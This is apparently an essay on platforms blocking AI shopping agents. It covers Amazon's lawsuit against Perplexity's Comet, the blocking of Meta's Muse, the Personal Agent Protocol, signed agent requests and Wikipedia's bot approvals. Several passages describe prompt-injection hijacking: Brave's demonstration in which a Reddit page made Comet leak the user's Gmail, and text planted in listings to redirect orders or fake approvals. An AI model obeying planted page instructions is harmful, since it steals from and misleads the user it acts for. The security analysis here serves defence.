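Google suspended its own customers for using its models in a way its terms forbade. Amazon's dispute with the AI start-up Perplexity is harder to judge, because the people using Perplexity's agent are Amazon customers shopping from their own accounts. Amazon argued that Perplexity broke computer-hacking laws by sending in an agent that Amazon had refused. In August 2026 an appeals court found that this argument would probably fail. But the court didn't give agents a right to enter, and Amazon has since blocked Muse, Meta's agent. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, but an agent that complies is easy to block. Its developer therefore has little reason to comply without some assurance of access in return.

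### How Comet's assistant shops

Comet is a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals judge Milan Smith (2026) describes how the Assistant handles a shopper's request to find something on Amazon. It takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant then follows those instructions in the browser. In a brief that the court relied on, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and its co-signatories explained that only the browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates directly with Amazon.

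An agent like this can work inside an account without anyone giving it the password. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that an agent that shares the browser's cookies (small files that can keep a user signed in) appears to the site to be "basically the user".

A browser normally identifies itself to a site with a short label called a user-agent string. Comet sent the same string as Chrome, and Amazon calls this posing as a human customer. Educated Guesswork points out that browsers commonly imitate each other, because many sites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" for this reason.

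Compatibility is a fair excuse for copying Chrome's name, but Amazon mainly wants to know when software is choosing what to click. A browser could signal that and still imitate Chrome in other respects. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed its user-agent string after Amazon blocked the Assistant. If it did, compatibility wouldn't explain the change.

### From Amazon's refusal to the injunction

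In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, to stop. Amazon says Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms, but later reversed its position. Amazon also says it detected Comet in the store in the summer of 2025 and told Perplexity in early August that all AI agents there must act transparently.

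Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. Perplexity presented the dispute as one about users' rights, saying that companies have "no right to discriminate against users" based on which AI those users choose to represent them (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Amazon's complaint presents identification as a small request, but Perplexity had good reason to think that identifying its agent would only get the agent excluded sooner. Smith records that Amazon had told Srinivas before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed in the store, and that an honest user-agent string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. That doesn't make concealment right, but it explains why a demand for transparency is unlikely to work alone.

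On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The judge had called it a close case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, and she treated Amazon's refusal as decisive. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarises the principle as covering continued access by agents that a website prohibits, even when the user has agreed to it.

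The CFAA also requires losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon met this threshold partly by counting the hours its employees spent building tools to block Comet. Almost any large platform that tried to keep an agent out could do the same, so the threshold would do little to limit such lawsuits.

The injunction to keep Perplexity's Comet out of Amazon accounts never took effect, although *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as having done so. The district court delayed it for a week, and the appeals court put it on hold the day it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

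### Why the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Smith reads "whoever" as a person or a company, so the Assistant can't be the one accessing the computer, however advanced it is. That leaves the user and Perplexity. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. The user entered Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it, but did not itself enter the servers.

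Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to have messages sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had agreed to the messages. Smith replies that the court in that case assumed Power Ventures had accessed Facebook and focused on authorization. The precedent Perplexity favoured didn't fit well either, because it concerned a browser extension that passively recorded pages people were already viewing, whereas the Assistant navigates the site.

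With no close precedent, the court also relied on the rule that judges should read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. This seems the strongest part of the opinion, because people shouldn't risk a federal charge for using an agent to shop.

The weaker part is how much depends on the route the data takes. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, it might have "accessed" Amazon, even though the shopper might notice no difference. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that agents face greater legal risk if they don't relay their traffic through the user's computer. That gives developers a reason to run agents inside the user's everyday browser, where a hijacked agent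 may be able to reach the user's email and other accounts. A hijacked agent could do less damage in a browser on a server, signed in to only one shop.

### What the ruling left open

The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under two hacking laws, based on the evidence so far. Smith says the court was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence). The court might also decide differently if Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely. Cooley's lawyers take this to include agents with greater autonomy and agents whose developers' servers contact the website directly.

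Contract is probably the most important route still open to Amazon. According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms bind customers, who agreed to them by opening an account, but they don't clearly bind Perplexity. Amazon could try to show that Perplexity accepted the terms itself or induced customers to break them. Otherwise, its simplest remedy is to act against the customer's account. So although the ruling protects shoppers from prosecution, it may make Amazon more likely to suspend them.

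Amazon asked the court to reconsider on 18 August. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for powerful and potentially destructive agents. The court denied the request on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the accusation is serious, because the August ruling depends on that being true.

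### Muse and the other exclusions

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026. Customers who used it to shop saw a pop-up saying that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse and Meta declined.

Amazon says an app that buys things from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. The comparison is only partly right. A delivery app runs its own marketplace between the restaurant and the diner, while Muse works inside the customer's existing Amazon account, which is closer to asking an assistant to place the order. But a restaurant that never agreed to be on an app still gets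 complaints when the food is wrong, and Amazon could reasonably expect the same from customers whose agent ordered the wrong thing.

Amazon objects that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and that it scrapes account data. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it uses them from secure storage.

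Both companies may be right about the credentials. Meta can hide a password from the model and still store it elsewhere, and a store of many customers' passwords is an attractive target for attackers. Delegated access would remove the need for Meta to hold the passwords, but Amazon would have to offer it. The Personal Agent Protocol, a sign-in standard written in response to these exclusions, is an attempt to provide that kind of access.

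Other platforms have set different rules. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned automated access without eBay's permission. It lists "buy-for-me agents" and systems that place orders without human review as examples, but the ban is broad enough that an agent that only compares prices may need permission too. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, sells a licence. A fee is a reasonable way to recover the cost of automated traffic or the value of the data, but a platform that charges one cannot easily claim that agents are too dangerous to admit unless the licence also requires safety measures.

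In China, 155 apps refused Doubao's phone assistant, an agent from ByteDance that operates other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping on it. Because the agent works across the whole phone, users can't just visit the website in a different browser. The security question is also harder, since one agent may be able to see a bank balance, a private chat and a shopping basket in the same session.

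### Deliberate bans and ordinary filters

Some agents are blocked by general bot filters rather than by a policy against agents. Websites have long used these filters, which may count requests, set puzzles or check whether a visitor moves the mouse as a person would. An agent that fills a basket in two seconds may look like the software that scalpers use to buy up concert tickets. After WeChat users with the Doubao assistant were logged out in December 2025, WeChat's owner, Tencent, told reporters that it had taken no special action and that its existing security checks might have been responsible.

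Amazon's block on Meta's Muse is clearly deliberate, since Amazon had asked Meta to withdraw and the pop-up mentions an AI agent. A generic error message is much weaker evidence of a deliberate block. The best test would be for the agent to identify itself and try again. If the platform lets it in, the filter had blocked it by mistake. If the platform still refuses, it either has a policy against the agent or hasn't built a way to recognise it.

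When a filter blocks an agent by mistake, the deployer needs a technical contact who can correct the classification, and the platform will often be glad to hear about the error. If the platform has banned the agent, the deployer needs to know why and what would persuade the platform to lift the ban. Disguising an agent makes both problems worse, because a filter is more likely to classify it as fraud and the platform has a better reason to ban it.

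### How strong the security case is

Amazon says that criminals could hijack Comet's agent and steal customers' data. This is plausible. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser maker, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. The page contained a prompt injection that let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and obtain email from their Gmail.

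An attack involving Amazon could start on another site or on Amazon's own pages, for example in a product photo. Browser makers can try to contain attacks from other sites by isolating sites from one another. Attacks from Amazon's own pages are much harder to stop, because the agent has to read the product page to do its job.

Even so, Amazon's evidence didn't impress the appeals court. Perplexity said that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully replicate the risks and that Perplexity had since addressed them. Only one of the cyber risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The court also gave little weight to Amazon's complaint that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, because customers had chosen to use it.

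Educated Guesswork doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browser flaws allow similar attacks and credit card fraud is easier. The comparison with browser flaws probably understates the risk from agents. Browser makers can patch an ordinary flaw, but nobody has a dependable fix for prompt injection. A serious browser flaw is also too valuable for criminals to use for stealing a tablet computer, while planting text in a product listing to hijack an agent costs almost nothing.

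The risk depends on how often agents encounter planted instructions, how often the instructions work, and how much each success costs. To use invented numbers, suppose one agent order in 1,000 involves a page with a planted instruction, the instruction works 2% of the time, and each success costs $200. The average loss is then 0.4 cents per order. If the instruction works 20% of the time, the loss is 4 cents. A retailer could absorb either amount or charge for it. But if attackers respond by planting more instructions, so that one order in 20 involves such a page, the loss at the 20% success rate rises to $2 per order, and a temporary ban on agents would be easy to defend.

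These figures depend on the agent and on how hard attackers try, which is a reason to admit agents with limits and monitor the losses. Besides requiring the customer to confirm each purchase, Amazon could bar agents from buying gift cards or adding a new delivery address. To enforce such limits, Amazon has to know which sessions involve an agent. Security therefore justifies Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves more than it justifies excluding all of them.

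If the user is legally the one who visits the site, the user may be responsible for an order that an agent places by mistake. In practice, the user will probably return the goods or dispute the charge, and Amazon and its sellers will bear some of the cost. A platform can fairly complain if a developer collects subscription fees and leaves it with the refunds, and that would justify asking developers to cover losses that their agents cause.

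### Advertising and the platform's own agents

Perplexity says the real issue is money. In a court filing quoted by Courthouse News, it said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon and can't be persuaded to buy extra products. Perplexity also accuses Amazon of trying to eliminate a competitor to its own agentic tools. Amazon did launch such tools in 2025, and Semafor's *Perplexity cries bully over Amazon's legal threats* reported when the suit began that Amazon was working on automated shopping tools similar to Perplexity's.

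The motive is plausible because sellers pay Amazon to place their products high in its search results, and an agent can skip those listings and rank everything by what the user asked for. Amazon lends Perplexity some support on this point by alleging in its complaint, among other harms, that Comet's users miss out on the individualised shopping experience Amazon has designed. Customers who choose an agent may be trying to avoid that experience.

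Amazon's commercial motive doesn't make its security concern false, however. It's also legitimate for a shop to earn money from advertising, which may help keep its prices down. Agents have commercial interests behind them too. Meta, for example, makes most of its money from advertising. Perplexity promises that its agent works only for the user, but users can't easily check whether an agent favours certain sellers, so a shopper who switches from Amazon's recommendations to an agent's may still be steered.

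Civil liberties groups worry more about the precedent. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists other tools that Amazon's theory could have threatened, including ad blockers, price trackers, translation tools and screen readers for people with low vision. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also filed a brief, called the ruling a win for user control and for research on online platforms. The threat to these other tools is a good argument against using hacking law to exclude agents. It is a weaker argument for requiring platforms to admit every agent, because a screen reader doesn't spend the user's money or obey instructions hidden in a page.

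### A conditional right to delegate

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu try to separate good reasons for exclusion from bad ones by proposing a compromise, a right of access for agents that meet a verifiable standard. A hypothetical example illustrates their point that the risk of exclusion can discourage investment. Suppose an agent would cost $10 million to build and would earn $30 million if the main shopping sites admitted it, but nothing if they refused. If the developer expects a 70% chance of refusal, the expected revenue is $9 million, which is less than the cost, so the developer doesn't build the agent.

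A protected right would make admission more likely for developers who meet the standard and give others a reason to improve. At present, an agent that announces itself to Amazon loses access, which gives developers a reason to hide their agents. Under this proposal, only agents that announce themselves could claim a right to entry.

The security case is the hardest test for the proposal, because platforms care most about resistance to prompt injection, and nobody can verify it well. A workable standard would have to rely on what a platform can check, such as who the deployer is, which permissions the user granted, whether the agent stays within a spending limit, and whether it keeps records. These safeguards don't prevent hijacking, but they limit the damage and make it possible to work out what happened. The platform would also need the power to suspend an admitted agent quickly, because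 otherwise a hijacked agent could keep its access until the dispute ended.

Amazon could write a standard that only its own agent meets, and developers would probably write one that is too easy, so the proposal also needs a third party, acceptable to both sides, to write it. Comet would have failed such a standard in 2025 because it didn't identify itself. Amazon would have failed too, because it refused Perplexity's products before seeing how they behaved.

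### What competition law requires

American law gives excluded agents little help. Even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. The Supreme Court has recognised narrow exceptions. In the best-known case, a ski company ended a profitable arrangement with its smaller rival. Perplexity would struggle to fit this exception because Amazon never had an arrangement to admit its agents. Perplexity would also have to show that Amazon has monopoly power in a properly defined market.

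EU law is stricter with dominant companies. Courts traditionally required a dominant company to share its infrastructure only if rivals couldn't do without it. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this test in a case about Google's refusal to let an app for finding charging points work with Android Auto, its software for cars. The court held that if a dominant company has built a platform for other companies' products to use, refusing one of them can be unlawful even if that product is commercially viable without the platform. The company can still refuse if admitting the product would compromise the platform's security or is technically impossible, and it can charge a reasonable fee.

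That is quite close to a conditional right of access, in which the platform must justify a refusal. It is unclear whether it would cover Amazon's shop. Amazon would presumably argue that the case doesn't apply because it built the site for shoppers and other companies' goods, not for other companies' software.

WhatsApp is an easier fit, because Meta offers businesses a programming interface for sending and answering messages. In October 2025 Meta changed the interface's terms to bar companies whose main product is an AI assistant, starting in January 2026 for those already using it. A travel agency could still use AI to answer its customers, but a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT could no longer operate on WhatsApp, although Meta's own assistant could. Meta said that the interface was meant for customer service and that the chatbots strained systems not designed for them.

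The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. In February 2026 it sent Meta its preliminary view that the exclusion broke competition rules, and said it intended to order Meta to restore access while the case continued. In March Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee. None of these steps is a final finding against Meta.

A fee addresses the complaint about strain better than a ban does, since heavy users pay for the load they create. But a high enough fee can also work as a ban, because a rival has to pay for every message while Meta's assistant doesn't face the same charge. To judge whether a fee is fair, a regulator would need to know how much it costs Meta to carry the traffic. The same question would arise if Amazon offered to admit Muse in return for a fee from Meta.

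## The Personal Agent Protocol: how an agent proves who sent it

Perplexity had little to gain by identifying its agent to Amazon, which would then have blocked it. The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, gives agents a better reason to identify themselves, because a company that adopts it publishes what agents may do on its site. Meta and Sierra, a start-up that sells AI customer-service agents, announced it on 6 October 2026, about two weeks after Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Other companies have been developing signed web requests, which identify an agent's deployer to the site. These tools don't show that an agent behaves well, but they let a platform withdraw one agent's access without banning its user, or block one abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent.

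### One visit, step by step

The Personal Agent Protocol's website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, illustrates a visit with a fictional example. A customer's new jacket isn't warm enough, so the customer asks a personal agent called Atlas to return it to a shop called Manzanita Supply.

Atlas first fetches a file named poppy.json from a fixed place on the shop's website. The file gives the shop's name, its sign-in server, the permissions an agent can request and the address of the shop's own agent, which handles returns. Other companies might offer a programming interface or ordinary web pages instead of an agent. Atlas then checks that the sign-in server lists the shop's domain. Without this check, an impostor might be able to send customers to a real shop's sign-in page and collect the access they granted.

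Atlas starts as a guest, with a short-lived token that ties its requests into one session. It can ask about returns without signing in. When Manzanita needs to see the order, Atlas sends the customer to Manzanita's sign-in page, where the customer chooses what to allow. Atlas receives a token for that access and, as with any delegated access, never needs the password.

A company can also let the agent sign in for the customer with an email address and password, but this gives up some of that protection. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for the draft protocol that keeps these credentials away from the AI model, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them.

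If Atlas has to use the shop's web pages, its browser proves which session it belongs to, and the shop applies the customer's permissions on each page. The shop can therefore tell the agent's session from the customer's own, which Amazon had trouble doing with Comet.

The access lasts until the customer or the company revokes it. The company can cancel the permission that one customer gave to one agent while the customer keeps the account, which is a narrower sanction than the ones platforms have mostly used. A company can also set different conditions for different actions. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking.

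### From the draft to version 1.0

The draft of 9 October let customers grant either read-only or write access. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, called this "the whole menu for now". A customer who wanted Atlas to return a jacket had to grant write access, which also covered every other action the shop put in that category.

Sierra released version 1.0 of the protocol on 13 November. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, reproduces part of an example file from the specification. In the example, a company defines its own permissions and describes each one in plain language. One lets the agent see orders, another lets it exchange or return items, and a third covers saved addresses. A customer could now allow a return without giving the agent access to saved addresses.

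The finer permissions still leave gaps. According to the example file, an agent doesn't need the address permission to enter an address at checkout. A hijacked agent with permission to buy things could therefore send them to a stranger, unless the shop checked new addresses separately. The file does label changes to orders as irreversible, which a careful agent could treat as a reason to ask its user first.

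Version 1.0 also makes it easier for companies to start with the basic features and add others later. It gives companies more ways to guide agents and receive feedback from them. The draft already allowed extensions for particular industries, and Shopify has helped write one for shopping.

Signed approvals, push notifications and payments tied to an approval are still only planned. Signed approvals would matter most in a dispute. Suppose an agent moves a customer's flight for $400 and the customer denies having agreed to it. If the customer approved the change in the agent's app rather than on the airline's page, the airline's only evidence may be the agent's report, and a hijacked agent could report an approval that nobody gave. Charles's software partly addresses this by having the company propose an exact action and the user approve that version of it, so an agent can't reuse the approval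 after the price has changed. A signature that the company could check would make the approval much better evidence.

### Who has adopted it

*Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page of its co-founder's announcements, describes Poppy as enabled for every Muse user and every merchant on the e-commerce platform Shopify. Park adds that Muse first checks for a Poppy file on every site it visits, and that more than 100 companies have signed up as design partners.

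These claims overstate how far the new version has spread. On 17 November Park checked the files of three Shopify shops and of Mercury, a financial technology company, and found that all four still used version 0.4. The specification makes the two versions incompatible, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't use those files. Shopify publishes the files automatically, so its other shops were probably on 0.4 too. Muse presumably reads the older version as well.

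The companies Sierra names as users are also at different stages. Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances, sort expenses and request transfers, which go through only after passing the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings and find upgrades, but is still developing a way to complete a purchase inside the conversation. Synchrony, a consumer finance company, is only exploring what agents could do.

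OpenAI, whose board includes Taylor, became a design partner on 9 October, but design partners don't have to use the protocol. According to poppy.md, no announcement had named Anthropic, Google or Amazon as a partner by 11 October, though about 60 more companies joined in November. Of the three, Amazon's absence matters most for Muse. Adoption is voluntary, and a company that adopts Poppy can still refuse agents, so the protocol doesn't settle the disputes that prompted it.

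### How a signed request identifies the deployer

A user-agent string is easy to copy. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, adds a signature that a site can check.

The deployer creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a fixed place on its own website. When the agent requests a page from another site, its software signs parts of the request with the private key and attaches the signature. The receiving site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the check succeeds, whoever signed the request had the private key, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. The receiving site can then connect the key to the deployer through the website that published it.

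Some details make the signature harder to misuse. Crawlbase, which sells web-crawling tools, explains that each request identifies its key by a fingerprint calculated from that key, so an agent can't use another agent's identifier. The signature also carries a label that stops anyone from reusing it under a different protocol. The draft standard recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, which limits how long a copied one can be used.

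A signature doesn't always identify the deployer, though. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* points out that many agents run on remote browsing services such as Browserbase and act for those services' end users. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks signatures that the hosting service adds. If a travel start-up runs its agent on such a service, an airline may learn only which company hosts the agent. The airline would then have to ask the host who deployed the agent, or suspend every agent the host signs for.

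### Visa's version for payments

Visa and Cloudflare introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops recognise agents that come to buy. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) compares it with Poppy. Visa's protocol proves an agent's identity on each request, while Poppy covers what the customer has allowed the agent to do, so a shop may end up checking both.

A shop can't use such a signature unless it knows which keys belong to agents it should trust. A card network would be a sensible keeper for a list of those keys, because shops already rely on it when they accept cards from strangers. The list keeper has to confirm that each key belongs to a real company before enrolling that company's agent. The list keeper also has to be able to remove an agent quickly, and shops have to notice the removal, or a stolen key will keep working.

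A mistaken removal would seriously harm the deployer, because every shop that relied on the list would turn the agent away at once. The keeper of a shared list should therefore give clearer reasons and decide appeals faster than a single shop needs to.

### Acting against one user of a shared agent

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud. A shop therefore receives requests from Meta's computers instead of from each customer's own. If one Muse user keeps making false refund claims, blocking the internet address those requests come from could shut out other people.

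Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes such agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the company's main principle is that users and sites should keep the same responsibilities to each other when an agent acts for the user, so a site should be able to hold a user accountable as if the user had visited directly. Cloudflare also argues that sites won't be able to block intermediaries once most traffic comes from agents, but it gives no figure for the current share.

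The practical tool is the Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare first offered it as a defence against fake accounts, by April 2026 at the latest, and in November recommended it for agents too. Hashing turns an input, such as a username, into a string that is always the same for that input but hard to reverse, so a site can use it to recognise a returning account. Cloudflare makes a separate identifier for each domain, so two shops can't use it to match up their customers. Because the identifier stands for an account, it probably doesn't help with an agent browsing as a guest.

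In an invented example, 20,000 customers use one agent service at a shop, and 40 of them abuse refunds. Each honest customer brings in $3 of profit a month, and each abuser costs $200. The shop can block the whole service or only the accounts it suspects. Its fraud checks identify 30 of the abusers and wrongly flag five honest customers. The example assumes that blocked people don't come back by another route.

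| | Block the whole service | Block flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers shut out | 19,960 | 5 |
| Abusers shut out | 40 | 30 |
| Monthly profit lost on honest customers | $59,880 | $15 |
| Monthly cost of remaining abuse | $0 | $2,000 |
| Total monthly cost | $59,880 | $2,015 |

Even if all 30 blocked abusers came back under new accounts, the second approach would cost only $8,015 a month. Blocking the whole service would be cheaper than doing nothing only if at least 296 of the 20,000 customers, about 1.5%, were abusers.

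The result depends on the users being at fault. If a bad update makes every copy of the agent order two of everything, the shop should pause the whole service until the deployer fixes it. Before blocking an account, a shop should check whether the service's other accounts behave the same way. If many do, the cause is more likely to be the agent or something it has read.

Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for managing personal agents. Rijo reports that a site can now block some agents on only the pages that carry ads. This protects advertising revenue without a full ban. Cloudflare also plans to take its ideas to standards bodies through a coalition, but it hasn't named the members.

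### What a valid signature doesn't show

The main limitation is that a signature shows who is behind an agent but not what the agent is there to do, as Prosopo (2026), which sells bot detection, points out. An agent with a valid signature can still copy a shop's whole catalogue. Poppy adds the customer's permission, but an agent can stay within its permissions and still order the wrong jacket ten times. Evidence of good behaviour has to come from other sources, such as logs and tests.

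Neely (2026) makes a related complaint in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, that a protocol can settle who may enter without settling who is liable for an agent's mistakes. The criticism is fair, although knowing which agent and customer were involved at least makes it easier to assign the cost.

Signatures are also only as reliable as the deployer's control of its keys. A thief who copies a private key can sign new requests, so short expiry times don't help. The deployer has to replace the key, and sites that have stored the old one may still accept it until they check the directory again. In the meantime, a site should suspend the stolen key and leave the deployer's other keys alone. Poppy's access tokens are better protected because, in Charles's software, each token works only with a fresh proof that the sender holds a particular key, so copying the token isn't enough.

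An attacker can hijack an agent without stealing its key. If planted text causes Atlas to change an order, Atlas signs the request with its own key and uses a permission the customer gave, so every check succeeds.

Bans are hard to enforce because a banned deployer can generate a new key pair in seconds and register a new domain for a few dollars, much as Apple's banned developers can open new accounts. Sites can respond by giving unfamiliar agents fewer permissions. A shop might limit a new agent to orders under $50 for its first month. A banned deployer would then have less to gain by starting again, but honest newcomers would face the same limit.

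### Privacy

Poppy can identify a user to one company without creating an identity that works everywhere, because Charles's software gives each company a different identifier for the same person. Companies could still compare names or delivery addresses, but the protocol wouldn't make that easier. Someone banned for fraud at one shop therefore has a clean record at the next. That disadvantage seems acceptable, since the alternative is a single identifier that companies could use to track people across the web.

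Even with separate identifiers, the agent's deployer may see its users' activity at every company. Neely warns that a party with this access can learn patterns of demand that no single business sees, and could use them to target advertising or charge people different prices.

Guests may not need to identify themselves. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes a planned system of anonymous tokens that would let a site confirm a visitor is a person or an authorised agent without tracking who it is. That could be enough for an agent comparing prices, but it would be much less useful for suspensions, because the site has to know whose access to withdraw.

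### Small and self-hosted agents

Signing requests is easy enough for a hobbyist with a website, but getting sites to recognise the signature is harder. Nemethi (August 2025) objected in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* that Cloudflare's programme required an application and a minimum amount of traffic, and removed inactive agents. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to book a dentist twice a year would never qualify. Cloudflare may have relaxed these rules since then. Nemethi also objected that Cloudflare had made itself the arbiter of which agents count, which is good for its business.

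Poppy doesn't guarantee entry to small deployers either, because each company decides which agents to allow. A shop could admit only Muse. Neely advises businesses to ask whether an uncertified agent could still reach them.

A platform has good reason to admit self-hosted agents through delegated access even if nobody has certified them. The person running the agent at home is both its deployer and its user, so signing in on the platform's page already identifies who is responsible. The platform can limit what the agent may do and revoke its access if something goes wrong. It would know less about the software than about Muse, but a signature from Meta wouldn't show how Muse will behave either.

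## Wikipedia: trial runs and approval for bots

The approval process on English Wikipedia can show how a bot behaves, which a signature cannot. Before the bot can work freely, its deployer has to describe the task in public and usually run a trial that other editors can inspect. Trials work well there because the tasks are narrow, every edit is public and bad edits are easy to undo. Purchases and private messages are neither public nor easy to undo, so a trial of a shopping agent would be harder to check and its mistakes would do more harm. Approval also does nothing about agents whose deployers never apply, and Wikipedia had several of those in 2026.

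### From request to approval

Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, defines bots as programs that generally make changes without a person deciding on each one. A bot needs approval for each task before it edits pages, uploads files or creates accounts. It also needs its own account, usually with "Bot" in the name, and its user page must identify the deployer, who has to repair any damage. A Wikipedia account is enough to identify the deployer, even if it doesn't reveal a legal name, because its editing history shows whether the person is competent. A retailer trying to recover a loss, however, would need to know whom to bill.

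The deployer posts a public request stating exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and at what rate, with links to discussions showing that other editors want the task done. Anyone can comment, but the Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically experienced volunteers, decides. A member of the group normally approves a short trial first, and the deployer reviews the trial edits and fixes any mistakes. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial. It can approve a simple task, or refuse a controversial one, without a trial.

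Wikipedia approves a bot only for the task in the request. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles would need new approval to remove deleted files. Deployers can make small fixes without asking, but should discuss larger changes first. The policy doesn't mention replacing a language model. Because a new model can alter everything an agent does, a platform that copied this rule should treat replacing the model as a larger change.

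An approved bot receives a "bot" flag, which relaxes some technical limits and hides its edits from the default list of recent changes. People therefore scrutinize its edits less after approval, which makes the trial more important. The flag also gives honest deployers an incentive to label their bots, an incentive Perplexity lacked on Amazon.

A bot can have administrator powers only if its deployer is already an administrator, and it normally loses them if the deployer loses theirs. Other platforms could likewise refuse an agent any permission its deployer couldn't be trusted with. When a bot edits at another user's request, Wikipedia prefers that it use delegated access through OAuth, so that the edit appears under that user's name.

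### Two requests and a slow queue

The deployer of Arjunaraocbot applied on 23 March 2024 to make "maintenance edits", such as adding or removing categories and templates. The policy calls for a precise task and evidence that editors want it, but *Bots/Requests for approval/Arjunaraocbot* (2024) contains little of either. It gives the timing of the edits only as "as required" and leaves the space for relevant discussions blank. The group denied the request.

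CopyPatrolBot got further in the approval process. According to *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024), a group member called Primefac approved a 30-day trial on 13 March 2024 and asked for a report afterwards. On 30 April, more than two weeks after the trial was due to end, Primefac posted a notice asking for the deployer's attention.

Other requests took much longer. In April 2024, Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval* page still listed DoggoBot 10 and AussieBot 1 as in trial, although their deployers had applied in March 2023. AussieBot's deployer owed the group a response, so the volunteers weren't the only cause of the delay. A list of open requests exaggerates the typical wait because requests that are decided quickly are soon removed from it.

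Wikipedia archives closed requests, so outsiders can count the approvals and refusals and read the discussion behind each one, which they can't do for Apple's terminations. A refused deployer can try again. Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator* explains that a refusal doesn't count against later requests, and that many respected deployers have been refused.

### Stopping a bot and reopening its approval

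Bots shouldn't normally exceed 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and during trials they should run slowly enough for people to review their work. Many bots have a stop button on their user page that other editors can use. Under the policy, editors who have a problem with a bot should try the button first and then talk to the deployer. If the matter is urgent or there is no button, they can ask an administrator to block the bot, but they must tell the deployer about the request. Administrators can also block bots that lack approval, go beyond their approved task or edit while logged out.

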